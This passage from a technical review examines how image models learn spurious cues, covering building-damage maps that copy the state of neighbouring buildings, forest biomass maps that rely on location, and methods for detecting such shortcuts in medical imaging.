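The detection figures in the first column include floods, but the figures for moved buildings in the last two columns do not. When the researchers moved intact buildings among damaged ones, the models labeled them as damaged in 73% to 87% of cases. When the researchers erased the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at the empty spot in 56% to 89% of cases.

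Guo and colleagues conclude that all nine models rely on the neighbourhood, but they give relocation figures for only seven. The other two, Damage-TriageFormer and KR-GAT, receive building outlines as part of their input. These two missed isolated damage about as often as the rest, and KR-GAT passes information between neighbouring buildings. They probably use the shortcut too, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

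The models' answers shifted both ways to match the new neighbours. If the pasting itself had caused these shifts, for example by leaving a visible edge, the answers would presumably have moved in only one direction, towards either "damaged" or "intact". The researchers also trained a comparison model that received only the building and a four-pixel rim. It still classified about 90% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones, so the building's pixels held enough information for a correct answer in most cases.

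### Other reasons for missing isolated damage

The shortcut does not explain all the misses. The comparison model, whose input excluded the neighbouring buildings, still missed 38% to 46% of the isolated destroyed buildings in the ordinary test set, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings among other destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues note that isolated damage is rare, with 4,742 examples in the training set, and that it may look different. A single collapsed house does not leave the wide field of debris that a destroyed district does.

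Faulty labels may also explain some of the misses. *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same dataset, shows buildings labelled "minor damage" that have no obvious damage in the picture. If some of the isolated damaged buildings are like this, no model could detect their damage from the image, and the true miss rate for visible damage is lower than a third to a half.

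Radar works through cloud and at night, so some systems compare an ordinary image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it. Five such models detected only 8% to 12% of isolated damaged buildings. A building-only model did no better, at 12%, so the low detection rate is mostly due to the radar images, in which a single damaged building leaves a weak trace.

### Floods, and when the neighbours are evidence

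Surroundings are a legitimate cue for flood damage, because xBD's damage scale rates a building with water around it as having minor damage and one surrounded by water or mud as having major damage. Guo and colleagues therefore excluded floods from the relocation results. When they removed the surroundings, a model's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the four damage levels equally, fell by 0.09 on floods but only 0.01 on other disasters. The scale also counts a nearby volcanic flow as minor damage, so applying the exception strictly would exclude volcanoes too.

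Even outside floods, the condition of neighbouring buildings differs from a cue like a watermark on a horse picture because it carries real information about a building and will do so in the next disaster too. Some reliance on it improves accuracy.

Suppose 95 of the 100 buildings in a badly hit area are damaged, and the building-only model misses 10% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. It will classify about 15 buildings as intact, of which about 10 are actually damaged, so calling all 15 damaged produces fewer errors than calling them all intact. If only 80 of the 100 are damaged, the model will classify 27 as intact, of which only 8 are damaged, so calling them all intact produces fewer errors. A model may therefore maximise its overall accuracy by labelling buildings in the worst-hit streets as damaged even when they look intact.

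People who look up a single building on a damage map usually want to know whether it differs from the rest of the street, and a map that copies the neighbours' damage doesn't show this. Buildings that differ from their neighbours are also more common in some disasters than in the xBD dataset. Excluding floods, 10% of xBD's damaged buildings stand in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the earthquakes of February 2023. Gas explosions, the edges of tornadoes and missile strikes also leave single damaged buildings in intact streets.

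On the outskirts of İslahiye, snow had changed how the ground looked between the two images. MambaBDA-S classified 11 of the 38 intact buildings there as damaged, apparently because it treated the change around them as a sign of destruction, although snow is not evidence of damage.

### An earlier test and two remedies

Melamed and colleagues had found the problem four years earlier using artificial images. They took pictures of the area around Palu, Indonesia, from before the 2018 earthquake and tsunami, and blended in one damaged building from an image taken afterwards. They ran the top five xView2 entries on these edited images and measured F1, which combines the share of damage found and the share of damage reports that are right. The five entries scored between 0.07 and 0.11 for destroyed buildings, while the fourth-place entry scored about 0.70 on real images of the same disaster. That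 entry's internal map of likely damage barely changed when the researchers changed which building was damaged, unless the newly damaged building was the largest in the scene.

The competition's scoring helps explain this. It compared damage pixel by pixel, so an entry lost little by marking a whole block as a single destroyed area. Melamed and colleagues also found that the entries often merged several buildings into one.

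They then trained the fourth-place entry further on their artificial images. On 45 real isolated damaged buildings and 45 undamaged ones, its F1 rose from zero to 0.51 for major damage and from zero to 0.19 for destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues tried the same remedy on their own model and found it less effective. The retrained model found 88% of the pasted buildings. On real buildings, however, its detection rate for isolated damage rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and the share of isolated intact buildings it correctly classified as intact fell by 2.8 points.

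The two results are compatible. The artificial images and the 45 real buildings all came from Palu, whereas Guo and colleagues tested on every disaster in xBD. The extra training may have helped the models recognize isolated damage in Palu without making them rely more on each building's own appearance elsewhere.

Guo and colleagues propose leaving the existing model as it is and adding two small ones, which they call experts. One sees only the building and its rim. The other sees the surroundings too, but in half of its training examples the researchers swapped them for those of another building in the same disaster and kept the original label. They also showed it buildings that disagreed with their neighbours five times as often. If $p_k(c \mid x)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to damage level $c$ for building $x$, the combined answer is

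$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log p_k(c \mid x).$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one very low probability can change the result. Suppose the only two levels are "damaged" and "intact", and the existing model gives a building an 80% chance of being damaged because its street is in ruins. The building-only expert gives 5%, and the other expert gives 30%. The product for "damaged" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.012, and for "intact" it is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.133, so the building is classified as intact. For floods, only the existing model is used.

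With this addition, the seven models with relocation figures classified 27% to 44% of the moved intact buildings as damaged, compared with 73% to 87% before. Overall scores rose slightly for all nine models, but most of the improvement was a reduction in false alarms. The addition would do little to help a rescue team find a single collapsed house, because all nine models still missed roughly 35% to 42% of real isolated damage. Detection of such damage rose for five models, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for three.

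### Use in real disasters

The nine models come from research papers and a competition, but the xView2 winner has a documented link to real use. The Defense Innovation Unit's *2020 Annual Report* says that this Pentagon office and its partners ran the competition in 2019, and that the top entries then assisted responders in the 2020 California wildfires, coastal hurricanes and the 2019–2020 Australian bushfires. It lists the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and California's state fire department among the end users. The report does not specify which entries they used, but the deployment code in DIUx-xView's *xView2-deploy* names the first-place entry as its source.

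Agencies also used xView2 after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. IKCEST's *How AI can actually be helpful in disaster response* (2023), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, lists Turkey's disaster agency, the World Bank, the Red Cross federation and the UN World Food Programme as users and gives the system's accuracy as up to 85% or 90%.

The results from İslahiye show that a high accuracy figure can mean little. Of the 2,496 buildings that Guo and colleagues scored there, 2,320 were intact, so a map that marked every building as intact would have been 93% accurate. The xView2 winner correctly identified about 22 of the town's 72 destroyed buildings. Some of the misses were probably due to the unfamiliar location rather than the shortcut, but the two added experts raised the number of correct identifications to about 30.

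The xView2 winner is therefore closer than any of the medical cases to being a system in routine use with a demonstrated shortcut. However, responders may have run a version with different training or settings from the one tested. No document links the shortcut to a wrong decision. The harm would also depend on how responders used the map. A model that assesses the street rather than the individual building can still help them send aid to the right district, which may be all they need on the first day.

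No one has published the same test of other damage-mapping systems in use, as far as their developers' accounts show. Microsoft's AI for Good lab has supported responses to 31 disasters since early 2023, according to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026). Its usual method, unlike that of the nine models, is to have an analyst mark some damaged and intact buildings in the new images and then train a model for that scene alone. This avoids carrying over patterns learned from past disasters, but a model can still learn from a single scene that damage comes in clusters.

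An independent study, *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025), compared two damage models with the known condition of hospitals and clinics after the Turkish earthquakes. According to Robinson and colleagues, Microsoft's map had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 43%, so it missed more than half of the damaged facilities. If the model relied on neighbouring buildings, it would miss damaged clinics in intact streets, which could explain the low sensitivity. Robinson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the software ignored rubble outside a building's outline. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring sensitivity separately for damaged clinics in intact streets and in ruined districts.

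The United Nations Satellite Centre began using another system, built with Google Research, in late 2025. UN Global Pulse, which leads the project, reports that the system has been used in 11 emergencies across nine countries. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, it produced preliminary damage scores for more than 385,000 buildings, and the UN Development Programme used the resulting maps to estimate debris volume. The system's output scored 0.84 to 0.94 for similarity to human analysts' maps, where 1 means identical.

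That comparison appears to use the density of damage across an area. If so, it would not reveal a neighbourhood shortcut, because a model could mark the wrong houses in each street and still match the analysts' density. Density is suitable for estimating total debris, but not for checking whether the system is right about individual buildings.

It is hard to say how many such systems exist. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) knew of only two formally documented deployments of satellite damage models, both by the Microsoft lab, but thought there were probably others. They did not count the xView2 deployments, although the Defense Innovation Unit had described them publicly. Their own system, which uses drone images, assessed 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and a person checked every output.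 When they trained 91 disaster workers to use it, the group asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. Users may therefore be unlikely to ask for a test on isolated buildings.

### Location as a cue in forest biomass maps

Maps of the carbon in tropical forests depend on estimates of biomass, the weight of living vegetation. Researchers measure trees in sample plots, train a model to predict biomass from satellite and climate data, and use it to fill in the rest of the map. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on central Africa, using measurements of 11.8 million trees combined into about 60,000 squares a kilometre wide. The research model used nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables.

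The model predicted 53% of the variation in biomass in the usual test, which sets aside random squares. But biomass in one square resembles that in squares up to about 120 kilometres away, and most of the test squares had training squares nearby. When the researchers divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and tested on clusters absent from training, the figure fell to 14%. They then removed all training squares within a set distance of each test square. The model predicted about 15% of the variation when that distance was 50 kilometres, and almost none when it was more than 100 kilometres.

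A model that received only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The likely explanation is that climate and terrain indicated each square's approximate location. Because they change slowly across a region, a model can use a particular combination of values to infer roughly where a square lies, then repeat the biomass of nearby training squares. Location would then be a spurious cue, as a hospital's staining was in the pathology models.

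Wadoux and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object to this kind of test. They argue that a map's accuracy is its average error over the whole mapped area, which a random sample of that area estimates correctly whether or not nearby places resemble each other. A test that keeps every test square far from the training data measures performance at distances that may be rare on the actual map. In their experiment with biomass maps, the ordinary random test came closer to the true accuracy than the spatial test. The random test was too optimistic when the plots were tightly clustered, but even then the spatial test was further off.

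The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Someone estimating the biomass of an unmeasured square between two measured ones can reasonably use its location, because nearby squares tend to have similar biomass. For that user, Wadoux and colleagues are right that the figure for 100 kilometres is too pessimistic. But the African plots were in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues concede that the random test also fails in that situation. Neither 53% nor 14% is a safe estimate of the map's overall accuracy.

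Their objection is weaker against the comparison with the coordinates-only model. That model matched the full one even with no distance between training and test squares, so the result does not depend on which test is right. It suggests that the satellite and climate data added little beyond location. The map may therefore only reproduce the pattern of the sample plots, which is a problem for scientists who use such maps to study how climate affects forest carbon. Ploton and colleagues copied the general method of two widely used carbon maps, which show opposite patterns in central Africa, but did not test those maps' own models.

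### Two stories with weaker evidence

People often cite a US Air Force test as an example of a shortcut. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from December 2021, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

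Simpson blamed the training data, but he did not identify a spurious cue. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles had all changed. Because a missile looks different from above, a model that had learned its true shape from the side could fail in the same way. The test is good evidence that the program was overconfident on unfamiliar images, but it does not demonstrate that the program relied on a spurious cue. The program was also not in use.

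An older story about a tank detector should not be counted as a known case, because no traceable source names the network, its makers or the photographs. The US military supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. In the story, the network did perfectly on the test photographs but failed in the field. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without were taken on sunny days. Such an error is plausible, since the COVID-19 models also learned differences between two sets of pictures.

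## How are spurious cues discovered?

Researchers have found spurious cues using several methods. Some test whether a suspected cue, such as a chest drain, changes a model's answers. Others show only that something is wrong, and the tester must then work out the cause. The methods also require different levels of access. Anyone who can submit images to a system can test it on edited ones, but inspecting its internal features requires a copy of the model.

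### Looking at the images

People sometimes discover a spurious cue by looking through the images and noticing a feature that correlates with the diagnosis. The pneumonia researchers learned this way that one department's X-rays had black and white reversed. Inspecting images by eye requires no software, but it shows only that a cue is present in the data, not that a model uses it.

People also miss some spurious cues because they cannot see them. For example, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that neural networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it.

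### External tests

A drop in an external test signals trouble without naming the cue, and whether the tester sees a drop can depend on the measure.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists labelled the Hanoi images by consensus, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports. But at the threshold chosen on NIH images, the network's sensitivity to fluid in the lung tissue fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked those images well.

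A tester who checked only AUC would have seen little wrong. Checking sensitivity would have revealed a collapse, but not whether a shortcut caused it, because sensitivity also falls if all scores are lower at a new hospital, even though the ranking stays the same. Similarly, the breast-screening product Mia kept its ranking but needed a new threshold.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the training data. The pneumonia study, for example, varied how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. Cues that are also present at the new hospital, such as chest drains, may still go undetected.

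### Comparing the four combinations of cue and disease

A tester who suspects a particular cue can label it in every test image, sort the images into four groups by whether the cue and the disease are present, and compare the model's results across the groups. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Images | Flagged by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 200 | 180 | Sensitivity 90% |
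| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 50 | Sensitivity 50% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 100 | 40 | Specificity 60% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 600 | 30 | Specificity 95% |
| All images | 1,000 | 300 | Sensitivity 77%, specificity 90% |

The model misses half of the patients with an untreated pneumothorax, even though its overall figures look respectable. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it raises false alarms for 40% of those with a drain and 5% of those with no drain.

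To check that a difference is not due to chance, write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the two sensitivities and $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the numbers of images behind them. The 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_1-p_0)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}.$$

Here that gives a range of 29 to 51 percentage points. With the same sensitivities but only 25 images in each group, the range would be 17 to 63 points, so a small test can detect a large effect but not measure it precisely.

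Wrong cue labels make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the "no drain" pneumothorax images showed drains, the sensitivity in that group would appear to be 58% instead of 50%. The comparison may also mislead because the groups differ in other ways. Drained pneumothoraces might be larger and easier to see, which is why the Munich researchers recorded their size. The hip fracture study addressed this problem by matching patients on many recorded variables.

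Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) used a test of this kind in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, then tested it on 100 patients, 25 in each of four groups. Its accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Even the balanced classifier did poorly in its worst group, and a single patient shifts a group's accuracy by four points.

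### Adding or removing the cue

The most direct evidence that a model relies on a cue comes from changing only that cue. Researchers did this to confirm reliance on the horse watermark, the COVID-19 markers and the dermatology cues, and to show that damage-mapping models classify a building's damage using the buildings around it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a score. Suppose a cue $c$ accompanied the answer $j$ in training. The score is the share of images that switch to $j$ when the tester adds the cue, counting only images that the model $f$ did not already assign to $j$:

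$$S = P\big(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big).$$

A tester can add a hospital's tag to 100 hand X-rays that a bone-age model did not classify as "pre-puberty". If 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty", the model's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as reliant on the cue if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1. Their experiments therefore compare extremes, and a real product could easily score in between.

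Editing an image to test for a spurious cue can itself affect the model. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network with 144 attention heads, components that gather information by giving some parts of an image more weight than others. One head gave heavy weight to text in the corner of chest X-rays. When the researchers covered the corner with a flat grey patch, the head's weight on the corner rose, apparently because the patch itself stood out. When they filled the corner with texture from the surrounding image instead, the weight fell in 158 of 200 images. A test that used only the grey patch would have measured the effect of the patch as well as the text.

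This is why controls matter. For example, the COVID-19 researchers swapped random patches as well as markers. But even a well-controlled edit tests only the cue the tester thought of.

### Masking the relevant region

Testers can use masking without first suspecting a particular cue. They black out the part of each image where the disease should be visible and check whether the model still beats chance. This requires a person or another program to outline that part in every image.

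In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest to train one network on full images and four others on images with either the lungs or everything else removed. They cut along the lungs' outline in some versions and used a rectangle in others. Removing the lungs with a rectangle also hides their shape and most of the heart.

Networks trained and tested without the rectangle reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions studied. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored between 0.60 and 0.77. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 conditions, so the networks mostly used cues that a doctor would not recognise.

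Those networks show that cues exist in PadChest, but retraining a network on masked images does not test the original one. To test it, Sourget and colleagues gave masked images to the network trained on full images. For every condition, it did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. This is worrying, though part of its poor score on the lung-only images may be because images cut tightly around the lungs look unlike anything it saw in training.

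In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans, which image the body in slices. The healthy and cancer scans came from separate public collections, made with scanners from different manufacturers. To isolate the scanner's noise, the researchers subtracted each slice from the next, which cancelled most of the anatomy, and then averaged small patches that had no visible pattern.

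| What the model saw in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the pancreas | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Only noise | 0.98 |

Each held-out test had just 17 patients, so the order of the last three rows means little. But a score of 0.98 from noise is very hard to explain without a difference between the collections. The researchers could not identify the difference. It could have been the scanner, the image-processing software or the timing of the contrast dye, and the public files lacked many of the relevant settings.

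Masking the relevant region doesn't reveal spurious cues inside it. Sourget and colleagues also tested models for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc masked, the models' AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers then enlarged the cut-out around the disc for one group of eyes, either the healthy ones or those with glaucoma. Even with the smallest enlargement, a model that saw only the disc reached an AUC of 1.0. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so the model was relying on a spurious cue inside the relevant region. Chest drains pose the same problem because they often cross the lungs.

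Removing part of an image can also create a cue. Software that prepares brain scans for Alzheimer's research often removes the skull. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that this led a network to rely on brain volume. Brain volume is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's, so it is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, but someone who inspected only the original scans would not have found it.

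### Saliency maps

Saliency maps can expose a cue that nobody suspected, as they did with the horse watermark. Adebayo and colleagues tested this more generally by planting cues in training images and checking whether explanations exposed them.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For each cue, they trained one model that relied on it and compared that model with a normal one that did not. They scored the similarity of saliency maps from 0 to 1, where 0.2–0.4 means weakly similar and 0.5–0.7 means moderately similar.

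| Hand X-rays with a planted tag | Three of the methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged image: similarity to the same map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal model, untagged image: similarity to each other | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

When the tester knows about the tag and chooses images that contain it, the maps highlight the tag. But they highlight it almost as strongly for a model that ignores it, so a tester could wrongly conclude that such a model relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably identified the blurred background as a cue, even when the tester knew about it.

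The last row represents a tester who does not know the cue and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. The numbers clearly support that conclusion for guided backpropagation, the method with the best result in the first row, because its maps for the two models look very similar. For the other three methods, the maps differ quite a lot by the researchers' own scale. The better argument for the conclusion is that, in practice, someone examining a single product has no normal version to compare it with, and would have to recognise a strange map without that comparison.

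The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median was still 3 for saliency maps. It fell to 2 only with a method that measures how much the model depends on concepts the tester has named, such as "stripes".

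*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But it also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it doesn't solve the practical problem of finding cues in a single product when there is no second model to compare it with.

Chapagai and colleagues more recently tested whether the maps help with individual patients. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and used this to predict which answers were wrong. Adding this measure to the model's confidence raised the AUC of the prediction by at most 0.011. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting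 by the maps slightly increased the share of false findings. The study covers errors of every kind, so it does not give a detection rate for shortcuts, but it shows that a chest-centred map is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

#### Pooling the maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, a method from the group that studied the horse watermark, sorts a model's saliency maps into clusters so that a tester can look at one cluster at a time. A feature that looks accidental in one map may stand out across thousands. In their comparison of ways to find and repair shortcuts, Delzer and Bender found that the method struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images broke the link between cue and answer. Strong shortcuts tend to arise from that last kind of data.

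OSCAR, the method of Achara and colleagues, replaces the human viewer with a statistical test. It divides every image into regions and ranks them by their importance to three models: the one under suspicion, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. Write $r_{TA}$ for the correlation between the rankings of the suspect model and the attribute model, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ for their correlations with the balanced model. A partial correlation removes the agreement that the balanced model can explain:

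$$r_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.40, which suggests that the suspect model relies on some of the same parts of the image as the attribute model for reasons unrelated to the disease. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measures varied with the strength of the link in the training data and could be used to distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. OSCAR can therefore work on cues that people cannot see. But the tester must still name the attribute, have labels for it and train two more models.

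### Contrast and sharpness

Real X-rays have features similar to the blurred background in Adebayo's experiment, because different machines and their software differ in the contrast and sharpness they give the whole image.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues looked for spurious cues with models they call detectives. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, split them at random into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart, which could learn only about contrast because none of the patients was ill. They trained a second detective for sharpness in the same way.

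Each detector then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 X-rays from a hospital group that had collected positive and negative cases over the same months. On the unaltered images, it should not separate positive from negative cases, and the AUCs were near chance, at 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. When the cue was deliberately added to one of the two classes, both detectors separated the cases perfectly.

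On COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, the contrast detective separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.81 and the sharpness detective with 0.84, though neither had learned anything about the disease. On three collections that medical professionals had put together, the detectives scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections. A model trained on the hospital group's images scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results are strong evidence that COVIDx contains contrast and sharpness cues, but weaker evidence that those cues caused the whole drop in the COVIDx model's score, since the two training collections may differ in other ways.

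Contrast and sharpness are harder to edit out of an image than ink, because disease also shows up as contrast and fine detail. A tester who blurs an image to remove the sharpness produced by the machine may blur the disease too. Tests can find cues that no viewer would spot, but Zhang and colleagues had to think of contrast and sharpness before they could test for them. Both tests might have missed a cue in the noise, like the one in the pancreas scans.

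### Generated counterfactual images

Counterfactual images can suggest cues that nobody had in mind, such as the tints and skin textures found in the audit of five skin-cancer classifiers. This method requires a trained image generator, experts to describe what the generator changed and, ideally, a direct edit of the suspected cue to confirm its effect.

The generator can introduce new cues. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detector on real chest X-rays and convincing synthetic ones, it told them apart almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 with the labels swapped). If a classifier's answer changes between a real image and a generated one, the difference in contrast could be the reason. The skin audit avoided much of this problem by comparing two generated versions of every lesion. Newer generators, which Sourget and colleagues summarise, change only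 a chosen area, but the tester must decide beforehand where to look for cues.

Experts also can't describe cues they have no words for, and rare cues may never appear in the generated pictures. The error rate of this method is less clear than that of saliency maps. Researchers could measure it by copying Adebayo's design, planting known cues in the training data and counting how many the experts name.

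### Inspecting a model's internal features

Fel and colleagues tried to automate the search. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to re-express the internal numbers of an existing chest X-ray network as 12,288 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and rated how spurious it was from 0 to 10.

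Thirty-eight features scored 8 or higher, including chest drains, heart monitor leads, text along the top border and black padding along the bottom. The researchers then trained the pneumothorax classifier to depend less on such features. Its accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.3% to roughly the 56.0% achieved with balanced training, and higher in some versions. This improvement is the main evidence that the classifier had relied on some of these features.

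The test conditions were favourable, however. Fel and colleagues had made the drain a perfect predictor, the instructions to the language model mentioned medical equipment, and the researchers used drain labels to choose the settings for the repair. A feature such as "chest drain crossing the lung" is also easy to put into words. The experiment does not show that the language model would recognise a slight difference in sharpness as spurious.

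Finding a cue inside a model does not prove that the model relies on it. In the study of attention heads, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head that focused on corner text in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. With two more heads off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. The researchers conclude that the shortcut survives because other parts of the network carry the same information. The figures are equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text at all. The head also focused on corner text in the original network, which was trained on everyday photographs and could not have connected that text with disease.

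Testers can also wrongly conclude that a cue is gone if they check only one layer of a network with a simple detector. In an experiment on bird photographs, Fel and colleagues edited one layer to remove the background information that simple detectors can read. A newly trained simple detector then recognised the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a more flexible one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, simple detectors could read the background again.

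### Which route found which case

The table sorts the known cases, including those in this section, by how they were discovered. Its last column shows whether someone looking at the image could point to the cue.

| Cue | How it came to light | Can a viewer point to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on horse photographs | Saliency maps, then editing | Yes |
| Hospital, in pneumonia models | External test, then varied training sets | Partly |
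| Chest drains | Comparing combinations of cue and disease | Yes |
| Markers and borders, in COVID-19 models | External test, saliency maps and generated images, then editing | Yes |
| Scanner and patient details, in hip fracture models | Comparing matched groups | No |
| Ruler beside a mole | Not documented | Yes |
| Surgical ink | Adding the cue | Yes |
| Scale bars | Adding the cue | Yes |
| Tint and skin texture | Generated images, then editing for tint | No |
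| Biopsy marks, in OpenFlamingo | Internal features, then adding the cue | Yes |
| Laboratory's look, in pathology models | Keeping hospitals apart in testing; internal features | No |
| Microsatellite instability, in models for BRAF | Comparing subgroups | No |
| Neighbouring buildings | Comparing subgroups and moving buildings | Yes |
| Location, in biomass maps | External test at increasing distances | No |
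| Contrast and sharpness, in COVIDx | Purpose-built detectives | No |
| Unidentified difference between pancreas scans | Masking and noise images | No |

University and hospital researchers found every case except the ruler, which was identified by Novoa, one of the network's developers. In several cases, such as hip fractures and pancreatic cancer, the researchers had trained the model themselves to study it. No regulator or doctor using a product found any of them. The closest to a user's discovery is the jump in Mia's recall rate, which Scottish researchers found using past screening images, but they did not show that Mia had learned a shortcut. Siemens Healthineers checked its prototypes for reliance on drains, a cue that outsiders had already reported.

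About half of the cues are things a viewer can point to. For most of the rest, researchers had a record of the hospital, the scanner, a laboratory result or a pair of coordinates. The exceptions are tint and texture, contrast and sharpness, and the unidentified pancreas cue. A diffuse cue that nobody has recorded is therefore much less likely to be on the list than a ruler or a drain, even if it is just as common.

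The bias is probably stronger for marketed products. Often the only test outsiders can run is to submit edited images, which works well for ink and scale bars. The evidence on tint and texture in Scanoma exists only because researchers had a copy of its model. Developers could run all of these tests on their own systems, but few studies report that they have. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

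Diffuse cues are easier to catch in one respect, because they often depend on particular equipment. A model that uses them may therefore fail visibly at the next hospital, whereas a model that uses drains may not. But the hospital may conclude only that the model does not work well on its scanner, and adjust the threshold or stop using the product. Unless someone investigates the cause, the case is recorded as poor performance at a new site and is not counted as a spurious cue.

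## How long does discovery take?

Time to discovery is the interval from the release of a system or dataset to the first public report of the spurious cue. Nine of the known cases have dates good enough to estimate it. The fastest discovery took less than four months, the slowest took about fifteen years, and the median was two to three years.

| System or dataset, and cue | Level of deployment | Release | First public report | First measurement of the effect | Delay to first report |
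|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, laboratory signatures | Dataset for research models | From 2006 | 2021 | 2021 | Up to 15 years |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, horse watermark | Dataset for research models | 2007 | December 2015 | February 2019 | 8 years |
| ModelDerm 2018, skin texture | Research model; a later version is marketed | 2018 | 2023 | 2023 | About 5 years |
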